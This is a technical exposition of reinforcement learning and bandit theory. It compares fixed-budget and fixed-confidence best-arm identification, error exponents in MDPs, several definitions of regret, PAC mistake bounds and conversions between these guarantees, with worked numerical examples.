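In the fixed-budget setting, the agent outputs a policy after τ steps and doesn't have to certify it. With two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the agent chooses the wrong one in about 2 percent of runs after 400 pulls. An agent that has to guarantee an error rate of at most 2 percent for every pair of arms needs at least (8σ²/Δ²) · ln(1/(3δ)) pulls on average, according to a lower bound in Kaufmann's lectures. Here σ² is the variance of the rewards, Δ is the difference between the arms' mean rewards, and δ is the allowed error probability. If we treat the rewards as normal with a variance of 0.245, this is about 551 pulls. The agent needs the extra pulls to rule out the possibility that the worse arm is actually very slightly better.

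Theorists usually describe how fast the error falls by an exponent,

I = lim −(1/τ) · ln P(error) as τ → ∞,

so that the error shrinks roughly as e^(−Iτ). For the two arms, I is Δ²/(8σ²), or 0.0051.

The exponent leaves out every factor that changes more slowly than exponentially. At 400 pulls, e^(−Iτ) is 0.13, but the true error is about 0.02. By the exponential term alone, reaching an error of 0.02 would take 767 pulls, but 413 are enough. For an error of one in a million, the two figures are proportionally closer, at about 2,700 and 2,200. The exponential term can also underestimate the number of pulls needed. An algorithm with an error of 100·e^(−Iτ) has the same exponent as one with an error of e^(−Iτ), but with this value of I it needs about 900 more pulls to reach the same error.

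### The error exponent of an MDP

Hu, Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exponent for discounted MDPs. Their agent estimates the MDP from its observations and outputs the best policy for that estimate. They assume that only one policy is optimal and count any other output as an error.

If the optimal policy no longer looks optimal in the estimated MDP, changing its action in some single state must look like an improvement. With 16 states and 4 actions, it is therefore enough to consider S(A − 1) = 48 single-action changes instead of comparing about 4.3 billion policies. When τ is large, the change most likely to be mistaken for an improvement dominates the error probability, so the overall exponent is the smallest of the 48 separate exponents.

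Each of these requires a search over alternative MDPs. To prefer a wrong action, the agent must have data that look as if they came from an MDP where that action is better. Many MDPs fit this description, and the error is most likely to happen through the one that the real MDP can most easily imitate by chance. In the two-armed example, it is a pair of arms that both pay with probability 0.55. In an MDP, the agent's exploration affects how likely this is, because a misleading average is less likely for an action it tries often. The best exponent is therefore

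max over exploration policies, min over wrong actions, min over alternative MDPs of Σ ω(s,a) · c(s,a),

where ω(s,a) is the share of steps that the agent spends on action a in state s, and c(s,a) measures how unlikely data from the alternative MDP would be for that pair. The problem is nested, since each exploration policy has to be judged against its own worst alternative. The shares also depend on the alternative, because unusual transitions lead the agent to different states.

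In a bandit, the agent can choose the shares freely. In an MDP, it has to enter each state as often as it leaves it:

Σ_a ω(s,a) = Σ P(s|s′,a′) · ω(s′,a′).

In the corridor, this means the ten pairs cannot all get equal shares of the steps. With equal shares, half of all steps would be "back" and end in state 1, but only a fifth would start there. The agent can try "back" in state 5 on at most one step in six, because it needs five steps on average to return to state 5 after each try.

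The nested problem is generally too hard to solve, so Hu and colleagues simplify it to a convex one. They fix the shares at their long-run values in the real MDP and replace the set of alternatives with a larger set that has an explicit formula. They also replace c(s,a) with a quadratic lower bound that is accurate when the alternative is close to the real MDP. Each wrong action then has a difficulty of

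L(s,a) = (2/Δ²) · [(1+γ)²v*/((1−γ)²ω*) + v(s,a)/ω(s,a)].

Here Δ is the value lost by taking action a once in state s, and v(s,a) combines the variances of the reward and of the next state's value. Among the optimal policy's actions, v* combines the largest such variances and ω* is the smallest share. The agent chooses the shares that minimize the largest L. For the two arms, where γ is 0, L is 196 and 1/L is again 0.0051.

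With γ = 0.99, the factor (1+γ)²/(1−γ)² is about 40,000. If the variances are similar, the solution therefore tends to assign hundreds of times as many tries to the apparently best actions as to the others, as far as the transitions allow. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, LazyGradient, keeps re-estimating the MDP and adjusts how often it tries each action at increasingly long intervals. It also takes some random actions so that it never stops trying any action entirely.

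LazyGradient's guarantee covers the hardest MDPs with Δ ≥ Δ₀, for some chosen Δ₀. In these MDPs, even an agent that can sample at will has an exponent of at most order (1−γ)³Δ₀²/(SA). The shares LazyGradient settles on achieve this exponent up to a factor of 1 − γ, which could mean 100 times as many steps at γ = 0.99. At the same γ, with 64 state-action pairs and Δ₀ = 0.1, the best exponent is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants, so the hardest MDPs would take billions of steps.

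The theory also assumes that the agent's long-run behaviour under any policy doesn't depend on where it starts. The corridor violates this assumption, because an agent that goes back in state 1 and forward elsewhere ends up in either state 1 or state 5 forever, depending on where it starts.

Hu and colleagues tested LazyGradient on a grid with 16 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, with 50 runs at each budget. The table shows the share of runs that output the optimal policy. QOCBA also allocates samples according to uncertainty, and PSRL follows the best policy for an MDP drawn at random from its current posterior distribution. Q-learning and actor-critic learn without a model.

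| Algorithm | 600 steps | 800 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyGradient | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QOCBA | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PSRL | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Actor-critic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Q-learning | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The lead over QOCBA is clear at 600 and 800 steps, but at 1,000 steps the difference, 50 successes against 46, could be due to chance. Even with 50 successes in 50 runs, the failure probability could be as high as about 6 percent.

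Some of LazyGradient's advantage comes from its initial phase, which collects data with a rule that favours rarely tried actions and rarely visited states. In one comparison this phase took 450 steps, three quarters of the smallest budget, and the rule did better than random actions, most clearly at small budgets. LazyGradient still beat all the competitors when it started with random actions.

A second test simulated a product launch with 50 market situations and 30 combinations of discount and advertising. With 2,000 steps for 1,500 state-action pairs, the agent could try each pair only 1.3 times on average. Hu and colleagues report the average value of the output policies instead of the success probability. LazyGradient had the highest average value, but each algorithm was run only five times, and QOCBA was too slow to include.

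### When the agent has seen similar problems

An agent can do better if it knows which problems are likely. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) assumes that the agent can practise on tasks drawn from the same distribution as those it will face. After the last step, its best guess is the answer with the highest posterior probability, and that probability is its chance of being right. The highest possible success probability for a fixed budget is therefore the expected value of the largest posterior probability after the last step.

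Exploration can be treated as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With a fixed budget, the agent receives no reward until the last step, when its reward is the largest posterior probability it assigns to any answer. For fixed confidence, Russo and colleagues add a "stop" action. Each further observation gives a reward of −1, and stopping gives λ times the largest posterior probability, with λ set so that the agent is right with probability 1 − δ. They train neural networks to estimate the posterior and choose the actions. On bandit and search tasks, the trained system performed about as well as algorithms designed for each problem.

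Prior knowledge can reduce the number of pulls an agent needs. Suppose the agent knows that one of the two arms pays with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5, but not which is which. It pulls both in turn and stops when one is ten payouts ahead, for example 60 against 50. It identifies the better arm in 98.3 percent of runs and needs 193 pulls on average, less than half the fixed budget of 400, because it can stop early when the evidence is clear.

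However, δ is now an average over the distribution of tasks. An agent with δ = 0.02 may fail every time on a type of task that makes up 1 percent of the distribution, which the usual definition of fixed confidence doesn't allow.

### From one setting to the other

A fixed-confidence algorithm becomes a fixed-budget one if the user cuts it off when the budget runs out. Suppose the algorithm stops with a wrong answer with probability at most δ, and stops within B steps with probability at least 1 − δ. With a budget of B steps, it then fails with probability at most 2δ. If the user knows only that the average stopping time is at most N, a budget of N/δ gives the same bound, by Markov's inequality.

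The user therefore needs to know how long the algorithm might take. For BPI-UCRL, the worst-case bound depends only on S, A, H, ε and δ, so it gives a valid budget for every episodic MDP of that size. This budget is usually far larger than necessary. Bounds that depend on the particular problem are smaller, but the user can't calculate them beforehand.

In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in bandits by trying several values of δ. Their method, FC2FB, divides the budget into equal parts and runs the fixed-confidence algorithm once in each, starting with a very strict δ and relaxing it each time. It outputs the answer from the first run that finishes within its part of the budget. For example, with 3,200 pulls in five parts, δ could be 1/65,536, then 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. If the original algorithm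 needs about A·ln(1/δ) pulls, where A depends on the problem, FC2FB needs the same number up to logarithmic factors.

These factors can be large in practice. For the two arms, A can't be much below 196. Even at that value, the guarantee for 3,200 pulls only bounds the error probability by 1.47, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Simply pulling both arms equally often gives an error probability of less than one in a hundred million.

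The reverse conversion requires knowing how hard the problem is. After 400 pulls, the probability of choosing the wrong arm is about 0.02 if the arms differ by 0.1, but 0.42 if they differ by 0.01. An agent that doesn't know how much the arms differ can't tell from the budget alone which δ it can guarantee. Tolerating errors up to an accuracy ε solves this. With ε = 0.1, a wrong choice matters only if the arms differ by more than 0.1, so about 420 pulls guarantee an error probability of at most 0.02 for any two such arms.

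### No single measure of difficulty

For fixed confidence and small δ, every valid algorithm needs at least about T*·ln(1/δ) pulls on average, where T* depends on the arms. Track-and-Stop achieves this bound on every bandit problem. It estimates each arm's mean reward, calculates the best share of pulls for each arm under those estimates, and pulls the arm furthest behind its share. A quantity like T* is called a complexity because no algorithm can beat it and a single algorithm achieves it on every problem.

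In *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), Carpentier and Locatelli showed that on at least one problem with K arms, a fixed-budget agent that doesn't know how hard the problem is needs about ln(K) times as many pulls as one that does. A fixed-confidence agent doesn't need these extra pulls. It remained unclear whether a fixed-budget complexity exists, and Qin posed this question in *Open Problem* (2023).

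Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, proved that if a complexity exists, it must be the exponent achieved by sampling the arms in the best fixed proportions, chosen with knowledge of the arms. He also showed that no complexity exists for two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. With normally distributed rewards, a complexity does exist for two arms, and his proof that none exists for larger numbers of arms needed at least e^(80/3) of them, or about 380 billion. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, reduced this number to three and extended the result to many other reward distributions. With normal rewards of equal variance, every algorithm has a problem on which its exponent is at most about 85 percent of the ideal one when there are three arms, and about 55 percent when there are ten.

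Goldberger's proof uses data that suggest arm 1 is slightly better than arm 2 and far better than arm 3. The data could be misleading, since either arm 2 or arm 3 might actually be best. The agent has to pull arms 1 and 2 to detect a mistake about arm 2, and arm 3 to detect a mistake about arm 3. Someone who knows the true problem can concentrate on the mistake that matters, but the agent has to divide its pulls between both.

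This doesn't contradict Balagopalan and colleagues, who compare numbers of pulls only up to logarithmic factors. But since a bandit is an MDP with one state, it also means that no exploration strategy can achieve the best exponent in every MDP of a class that includes bandits with three or more arms.

It also affects how to read the guarantee for LazyGradient. Hu and colleagues derive the exponent for a fixed exploration policy, then judge their adaptive algorithm by the shares it settles on. Goldberger points out that an algorithm can settle on the best shares and still have a worse exponent than a fixed policy with those shares. Its errors come mainly from rare runs with misleading data, which can also lead the agent to explore in the wrong places.

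## What regret measures and what it hides

Regret adds up the reward that an agent gives up while it learns, which a fixed-budget guarantee ignores. If the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, its shortfall in that episode is

Δ_k = V*(s₁) − V^π_k(s₁),

and its regret after T episodes is R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

In the corridor with ten-step episodes, an agent that never leaves state 1 earns 1.0 per episode instead of 5.0, so its regret after 100 episodes is 400. Regret is calculated from expected values, not the rewards of a particular episode, so an agent that follows the optimal policy but happens to slip at every step earns nothing in that episode and adds nothing to its regret.

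### Three kinds of bound

Regret varies from run to run, so a bound has to specify which runs it covers. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, distinguish three common forms, where F is a formula that may also depend on S, A and H:

- Expected regret: E[R(T)] ≤ F(T).
- High-probability regret: P(R(T) > F(T, δ)) ≤ δ for a given T.
- Uniform high-probability regret: P(R(T) > F(T, δ) for some T) ≤ δ.

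Rare failures can dominate expected regret. Suppose an agent loses a total of 50 before it finds the optimal policy in 99 percent of runs, and gets stuck in state 1 in the other 1 percent. With δ = 0.01, its regret satisfies a bound of 50 for all T at once. But its expected regret is about 450 after 10,000 episodes and grows by 0.04 with each further episode.

A regret bound for a given T also allows different runs to exceed it at different times. If an agent had an independent 5 percent chance of exceeding its bound at each of 100 checkpoints, only about 0.6 percent of runs would stay within the bound at all of them. This limitation matters for a system with no planned end.

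Theorists often derive a bound on expected regret from a high-probability bound by setting δ to 1/T. When the high-probability bound fails, the agent can lose at most H per episode, or HT over T episodes, so failures add at most δ · HT = H to the expected regret. This choice of δ requires T to be set in advance. It also makes the agent explore slightly more, because its confidence intervals widen as δ shrinks.

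### How fast regret grows

In the worst case, regret grows as the square root of T. An agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² pulls to detect a difference of Δ between the two arms. If Δ is much larger than 1/√T, the agent finds the better arm early, and if Δ is much smaller, choosing the wrong arm adds little regret. Regret is largest when Δ is around 1/√T, because the agent may then choose wrongly for most of the run and lose about T · 1/√T = √T.

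For episodic MDPs, the worst-case rate is

√(H³SAT)

if the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. If they stay the same, the rate is smaller by a factor of √H. Authors who let T count steps instead of episodes write the same rate differently, as √(H²SAT) in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), for example.

UCBVI, an algorithm from 2017, achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and adds a bonus to the reward of every action, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often. It then works backwards from the last step to find the policy that looks best with the bonuses included.

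After n tries of an action, the bonus is roughly c/√n, where c reflects how much the value of the next state varies. The bonuses limit how much the agent can lose, and over N tries they add up to about 2c√N. The agent takes HT steps in all, and there are HSA combinations of step, state and action. The total is largest if the agent spreads its steps evenly across these combinations, which gives about c · √(HSA · HT). *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that the variances over a whole episode add up to only about H², rather than the H³ that values as high as H might suggest. A typical c is therefore about √H, and the total becomes √(H³SAT).

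In the ten-step corridor, this is 100√T, ignoring constants. It allows an average loss of 1 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.1 per episode after a million.

Jin and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which stores no model of the MDP, achieves regret within a factor of √H of the best rate if it uses similar bonuses. With ε-greedy exploration instead, it can take exponentially long to learn, and its regret can grow linearly with the number of steps throughout that time.

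Until recently, every known upper bound exceeded the lower bound by some power of log T. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removed this factor for expected regret. The logarithm in UCBVI's bonus is the same size whether an action has been tried once or a million times, which multiplies the regret by about log T, or about 9 after 10,000 episodes. The paper's algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, uses a logarithm that shrinks as the number of tries grows. The smaller bonuses sometimes leave an estimate below the true value, so the agent is no longer reliably optimistic. The proof shows, however, that these underestimates add only about √(H³SAT) to the regret.

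The bound has a second term, H³S²A(log T)², which is larger at first. For the ten-step corridor, the square-root term overtakes it only after about 100 billion episodes, again ignoring constants.

### One unbroken run

Without episodes, there is no start state to return to and no natural unit for the shortfall. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the agent's rewards with ρ*, the highest long-run average reward per step:

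R(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where T now counts steps. In the corridor, ρ* is 1. Even an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start has an expected regret of 5, because it earns nothing on its way to state 5.

The R-MAX agent with m = 10 has a regret of about 179 when it finishes exploring and still around 180 after 10,000 steps. An agent that never leaves state 1 has a regret of 9,000 by then.

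Regret in a single run depends on the diameter D, because one wrong action can take the agent somewhere it needs up to D steps to get back from. Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, explores optimistically like BPI-UCRL, but recomputes its policy only when it has doubled its number of tries of some state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

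for all T > 1 at once. In the corridor, D and S are both 5. With δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds T for the first 29 million steps, and until then it is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than 1 per step.

"Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" also proves that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some MDP. UCRL2's bound is larger by a factor of √(DS), and it took years to remove that factor.

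Later work also replaced the diameter with the span, which is never larger. In the corridor, the span is 5, because an agent that starts in state 1 instead of state 5 misses five rewards on average. Adding the pit makes √D about 600 times larger, but an agent that starts in the pit can leave it in one step, so the span rises only to 6.

Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, presented the first algorithm that is practical to compute and whose regret grows as √(span · S · A · T), up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't need to know the span in advance, but its guarantee reaches this rate only once T exceeds span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰, which is about 10⁴¹ steps for the corridor. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, reduced this threshold to span² · S³ · A, or about 6,000 steps, ignoring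 constants and logarithms. If the environment is deterministic, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with T.

### Why discounting is awkward

With discounted rewards, regret usually compares values along the agent's own path. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) defines it as the sum of V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) over the states s_t that the agent visits, and shows that the worst-case rate is √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors.

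Jaksch and colleagues consider this notion of regret less natural. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, yet the sum gives a shortfall at step 1,000 the same weight as one at step 1. An agent can also have no regret while earning very little. In the corridor with γ = 0.5, the optimal action in state 1 is to go back, so an agent that stays there has no discounted regret, although it loses 0.9 per step by the average-reward measure.

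The benchmark also changes with the agent's current state. Suppose an action in state 1 drops the agent into a pit with no exit. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes this action on its first step has a shortfall of 5.94 at that step and none afterwards, because even the optimal policy is worth nothing in the pit. In an episodic problem, the agent would return to state 1 for the next episode and incur another shortfall if it repeated the mistake. This is a fundamental limitation of learning in discounted MDPs, according to He and colleagues, who acknowledge that low regret doesn't ensure that the agent has learned a good policy.

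*Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2020) gives a reason to prefer a discounted benchmark for short runs. In its example, an agent starts in a region with rewards of up to 1 per step. A better region offers up to 3, but reaching it requires passing through N states that each give a reward of −1. With N = 1,000 and only 1,000 steps, the agent should stay where it is. If the best average rewards in the two regions are 1 and 3, its average-reward regret is then about 2,000, even though no agent could have done better.

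An alternative definition of regret, γ-regret, sums (1−γ)V*(s_t) − r_t, so γ determines the benchmark's effective horizon. There are other definitions, and *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) notes that there is no formal conversion between two of them. A discounted regret bound therefore means little unless the definition of regret is stated.

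### The same regret from different mistakes

Dann and colleagues point out that regret and PAC bounds for episodic problems describe the same sequence of shortfalls, Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on. Regret is the sum of the first T shortfalls. A PAC bound in their sense limits how many shortfalls exceed ε, which is the episodic version of counting mistakes.

Suppose that over 10,000 episodes, agent A loses 1 in each of 100 episodes and nothing in the rest, while agent B loses 0.01 in every episode.

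| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after 10,000 episodes | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes at ε = 0.05 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistakes at ε = 0.005 | 100 | 10,000 |

If each episode is the treatment of one patient, A might cause 100 severe complications, while B might cause a slight side effect in every patient. Dann and colleagues use this contrast to argue that regret is too coarse for high-stakes decisions.

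Regret also doesn't show when the losses occur. Agent A might make all its mistakes in the first 100 episodes, or it might spread them over the 100 episodes numbered 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., 10,000. If it continued the second pattern, its regret after T episodes would never exceed √T, so it would satisfy a square-root bound while making severe mistakes forever. Someone who stopped it after episode 10,000 and kept its latest policy would get a bad one.

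A count of mistakes at a single ε has the opposite weakness, because it ignores losses smaller than ε. At ε = 0.05, agent B never makes a mistake, yet its regret reaches 10,000 after a million episodes. Many PAC algorithms behave this way because they are designed to stop learning once their policy is within ε of the best.

The table also shows an advantage of regret, which is that it needs no ε. Counting mistakes requires choosing ε, and the choice can reverse the ranking. B looks better than A at ε = 0.05 but worse at ε = 0.005. Regret also measures losses in the same units as rewards.

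### What learning costs

Regret is measured in units of reward, so we can use it to decide how much exploration is worth the reward it gives up. Splitting 400 pulls equally between the two arms identifies the better one in 98 percent of runs, with an expected regret of 20. Whether that regret is worth accepting depends on what happens after the 400 pulls.

Suppose the arms are treatments that cure 60 and 50 percent of patients, and there are 1,000 patients in all. Doctors test both treatments equally on the first n patients and give the rest whichever did better. The expected number of lost cures is

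0.05n + 0.1 · (1,000 − n) · P(wrong choice).

The number of lost cures is lowest at around n = 200, with about 16, compared with 21 for n = 400. With 10,000 patients, the best n rises to about 550, with 36 lost cures, compared with 41 for n = 400. The doctors didn't have to choose an acceptable failure probability, because the number of patients determines how much certainty is worth testing for.

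The calculation does require knowing how much the treatments differ. The bandit algorithm UCB balances the same costs without this knowledge. After t pulls, it chooses the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(α · ln(t)/N),

where N is the number of times it has pulled that arm and α sets the amount of exploration. As the evidence builds up, it tries the worse arm less and less often, but never stops entirely. Kaufmann gives a bound on its regret that grows only as ln T for any particular bandit. The fixed test of 400 patients has a 2 percent chance of settling on the worse treatment for good, so its expected loss grows in proportion to T and reaches about 2,200 cures after a million patients.

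UCB rarely pulls arms that look worse, which makes it less suitable for finding the best arm quickly. In an example from Kaufmann's lectures, a variant of UCB pulled one arm 436 times and no other arm more than 31 times. An algorithm designed to identify the best arm pulled its top two arms 771 and 459 times, because it needed evidence about both.

Regret therefore suits a trial whose participants matter as much as later patients, or a website test in which every lost sale costs money. If one severe complication is worse than a hundred mild ones, the doctors should also count the episodes whose shortfall exceeds the threshold for serious harm.

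In a simulator, failures do no harm, so the 20 lost rewards are irrelevant and only the 98 percent matters. The success probability, or the number of samples needed for a certified answer, is then the better measure. Jin and colleagues note that if the simulator can start in any state, sampling all state-action pairs uniformly at random is the most efficient way to find an optimal policy. An agent that did this in the real world could have enormous regret.

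A system that never stops learning has no final policy to test. A regret bound that holds for all T limits its total loss up to any point, and a bound on mistakes limits how often it can fail badly over its lifetime. Its operator can't calculate regret from the reward log, because the optimal value is unknown. But if two algorithms run for the same number of episodes in the same environment, the difference in their expected regret is the difference in their expected total rewards, because the optimal value cancels out.

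## Turning one guarantee into another

An agent with a PAC guarantee can limit its regret, and an agent with low regret can output a near-optimal policy. Both conversions take only a few lines of arithmetic, but the resulting guarantee is usually much weaker than that of an algorithm designed for the purpose. Some pairs of guarantees can't be combined, at least by agents that don't choose their actions at random.

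### Explore, then commit

Suppose an agent needs C/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, and can lose at most 1 per episode. It can explore until it has such a policy and then follow it for the rest of the run, a strategy known as explore-then-commit. Its regret after T episodes is at most

C/ε² + εT.

A smaller ε means more exploration but smaller losses afterwards. The sum is smallest at ε = (2C/T)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9 · C^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With C = 1 and a million episodes, the best ε is about 0.013. The agent explores for 6,300 episodes and may lose another 12,600 after that, so the regret bound is about 19,000. A regret of √T would be 1,000.

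The same formula holds for an agent that never commits but makes at most C/ε² mistakes, because it loses at most 1 in each episode where it makes a mistake and at most ε in every other episode.

According to Jin and colleagues, if the agent needs C/ε^β episodes, its regret grows as T^(β/(1+β)). For Delayed Q-learning, whose bound on episodes grows as 1/ε⁴, the regret bound grows as T^(4/5). With the same C and T as before, the regret bound is about 104,000.

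*√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (2019) notes that T^(2/3) is the best regret rate one can derive from a PAC guarantee alone. Dann and colleagues show why with an agent that follows the worst policy for C/ε² episodes and forever after follows one exactly ε worse than the best. This agent satisfies the PAC bound, but its regret is at least of order T^(2/3) for every T. Most real learners improve while they explore, which a PAC bound for a single ε doesn't capture. For example, if an agent lost 1/√k in episode k, its regret after a million episodes would be only about 2,000.

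Explore-then-commit can also fail because the learner returns a bad policy. This happens with probability δ, and the agent may then lose up to 1 in every later episode, so the regret bound holds only with probability 1 − δ.

### Drawing a policy from the run

In the other direction, keeping a low-regret agent's last policy isn't safe, because that policy may be a bad one. The earlier agent made severe mistakes in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, but only 100 of its first 10,000 policies are bad, so a policy drawn at random from those 10,000 is optimal with probability 0.99.

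In general, if the agent draws its output uniformly from the K policies it has followed, the expected shortfall of the output is E[R(K)]/K. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, and gives

P(shortfall > ε) ≤ E[R(K)]/(Kε).

If the expected regret is √K, the right-hand side is 1/(ε√K), so a failure probability of δ requires 1/(ε²δ²) episodes. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 40,000 episodes. A direct method that needs ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes would take about 300, ignoring constant factors.

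A tighter inequality wouldn't improve this bound, because the random draw can fail this often. Suppose an agent loses slightly more than 0.1 in each of 2,000 of its 40,000 episodes and nothing in the others. Its regret is about 200, which is the square root of 40,000, and the draw picks a policy from one of those 2,000 episodes with probability 0.05.

Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, work out the result for UCBVI. The number of episodes grows as

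SAH³ · log(1/δ)/(ε²δ²),

which is optimal in everything except δ. Jin and colleagues state their conversion for a success probability of 2/3, where 1/δ² is only 9. At δ = 0.05 it is 400. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets δ to 1/log(SAH), so that the cost looks like just another logarithmic factor. For a problem with SAH = 1,000, however, this δ is still 0.14.

The user has to know the regret bound in advance to choose K. As Tirinzoni and colleagues point out, this rules out bounds that depend on unknown properties of the MDP. Like Fiechter's guarantee, the result covers only the start state.

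### Making failure less likely

One way to avoid the factor 1/δ² is to keep all K policies and draw one of them at random for each future episode. The expected loss per episode is then exactly R(K)/K, so the result no longer depends on a single draw. If the regret is at most √(K · ln(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, about 300 episodes are enough in the example. *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) proves a result of this kind for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, such as a patient's age, before it chooses an arm.

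The drawback is that a mixture with a good average can include a few terrible policies. In the ten-step corridor, a mixture with an average loss of 0.1 could use the always-back policy, which loses 4 per episode, in 2.5 percent of episodes. The method also needs a regret bound that holds with high probability, because a bound on expected regret would require Markov's inequality again.

In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) choose a single policy by testing several candidates. They run the low-regret algorithm M times independently, each time just long enough that a policy drawn at random from the run is good with probability at least 1/2. They then test each of the M drawn policies for N episodes and output the one with the highest average reward. The probability that all M candidates are bad is at most 2^−M, and if N is large enough, the test averages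 are rarely misleading.

Suppose the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1 and the regret after K episodes is √K. For ε = 0.1, it is enough to find a candidate within 0.05 of the best and test each candidate to an accuracy of 0.025. At δ = 0.05, this takes five runs of 1,600 episodes and about 4,500 test episodes per candidate. The total is about 30,000 episodes, only slightly better than the 40,000 needed for a single draw. At δ = 0.001, the total is about 105,000 episodes, compared with 100 million for a single draw. For an MDP, the number of test episodes doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, so testing takes up a smaller share of the total in large problems.

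A better stopping rule can avoid the conversion. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that BPI-UCRL explores in essentially the same way as a version of UCBVI. But BPI-UCRL uses its confidence bounds to decide when to stop and which policy to output, and its worst-case sample complexity grows only as log(1/δ). The factor 1/δ² therefore comes from drawing the output policy at random, not from how the agent explores.

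### Why regret doesn't limit the number of mistakes

These methods produce a good policy, but they don't bound how many mistakes the original agent makes. If its regret over the first T episodes is at most √T, at most √T/ε of those episodes can be mistakes. With ε = 0.1, this allows up to 10,000 mistakes in the first million episodes and up to 100,000 in the first 100 million.

Dann and colleagues prove that an agent can satisfy any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, and still make infinitely many mistakes. Suppose the bound is ln T. An agent stays within it if it loses 1 each time ln k passes a whole number, in episodes k = 3, 8, 21, 55 and so on, and follows the optimal policy otherwise. This agent makes 13 mistakes in the first million episodes and infinitely many overall.

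They also prove the converse, that a PAC learner can stay ε/2 below the optimum forever, in which case its regret grows in proportion to T, as agent B's does.

### Two bandits that look alike

These agents are designed to behave badly, but sensible algorithms cannot satisfy both guarantees either. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, for all two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, have both expected regret that grows more slowly than T and a finite bound on its mistakes at every small ε.

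The proof compares two bandits that differ only in their second arm.

| | Arm 1 pays with probability | Arm 2 pays with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit X | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Bandit Y | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Suppose an agent has a finite PAC bound N at ε = 0.04. In bandit X, every pull of arm 2 loses 0.05, so it counts as a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent therefore pulls arm 2 at most N times in the entire run.

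The same data can also occur in bandit Y. Each result of arm 2 has probability 0.5 in bandit X and at least 0.4 in bandit Y. A sequence with at most N pulls of arm 2 is therefore at least 0.8^N times as likely in Y as in X. An agent that sees such a sequence in Y gives up on the better arm and loses 0.05 on every later pull. Its expected regret in Y is at least

(1 − δ) · 0.8^N · 0.05 · (T − N),

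which grows in proportion to T.

The factor 0.8^N is tiny for large N, but it allows for the least likely data. If arm 2 pays on 50 of 100 pulls, which is typical in bandit X, the data are about 0.13 times (0.96⁵⁰) as likely in bandit Y as in X. An agent that abandons arm 2 after seeing such data therefore runs a considerable risk of abandoning the better arm.

To avoid this, an agent has to keep returning to the arm that looks worse. UCB does this, which keeps its expected regret low but causes infinitely many mistakes in bandit X.

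### An exception for agents that choose at random

The proof treats every pull of the worse arm as a mistake. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that this is true only of deterministic agents, whose data fully determine their next action. A randomised agent assigns a probability to each arm, and its shortfall is the average loss under those probabilities.

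Suppose one arm is worse by 0.1 and the agent pulls it with probability 1/t at step t. The agent will almost certainly pull that arm infinitely often. But the policy's shortfall at step t is 0.1/t, so with a tolerance of 0.01, only the first nine steps count as mistakes.

Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm from 1933, draws a plausible average reward for every arm from its current posterior distribution at each step and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Sukenik and Merlis prove that, for every ε, its expected number of mistakes over an infinite run is at most of order K³/ε² with K arms. Markov's inequality turns this into a PAC bound for any δ, and Thompson sampling also has low expected regret. It therefore has both of the guarantees that the impossibility theorem rules out. The theorem needs the added condition that the agent is deterministic.

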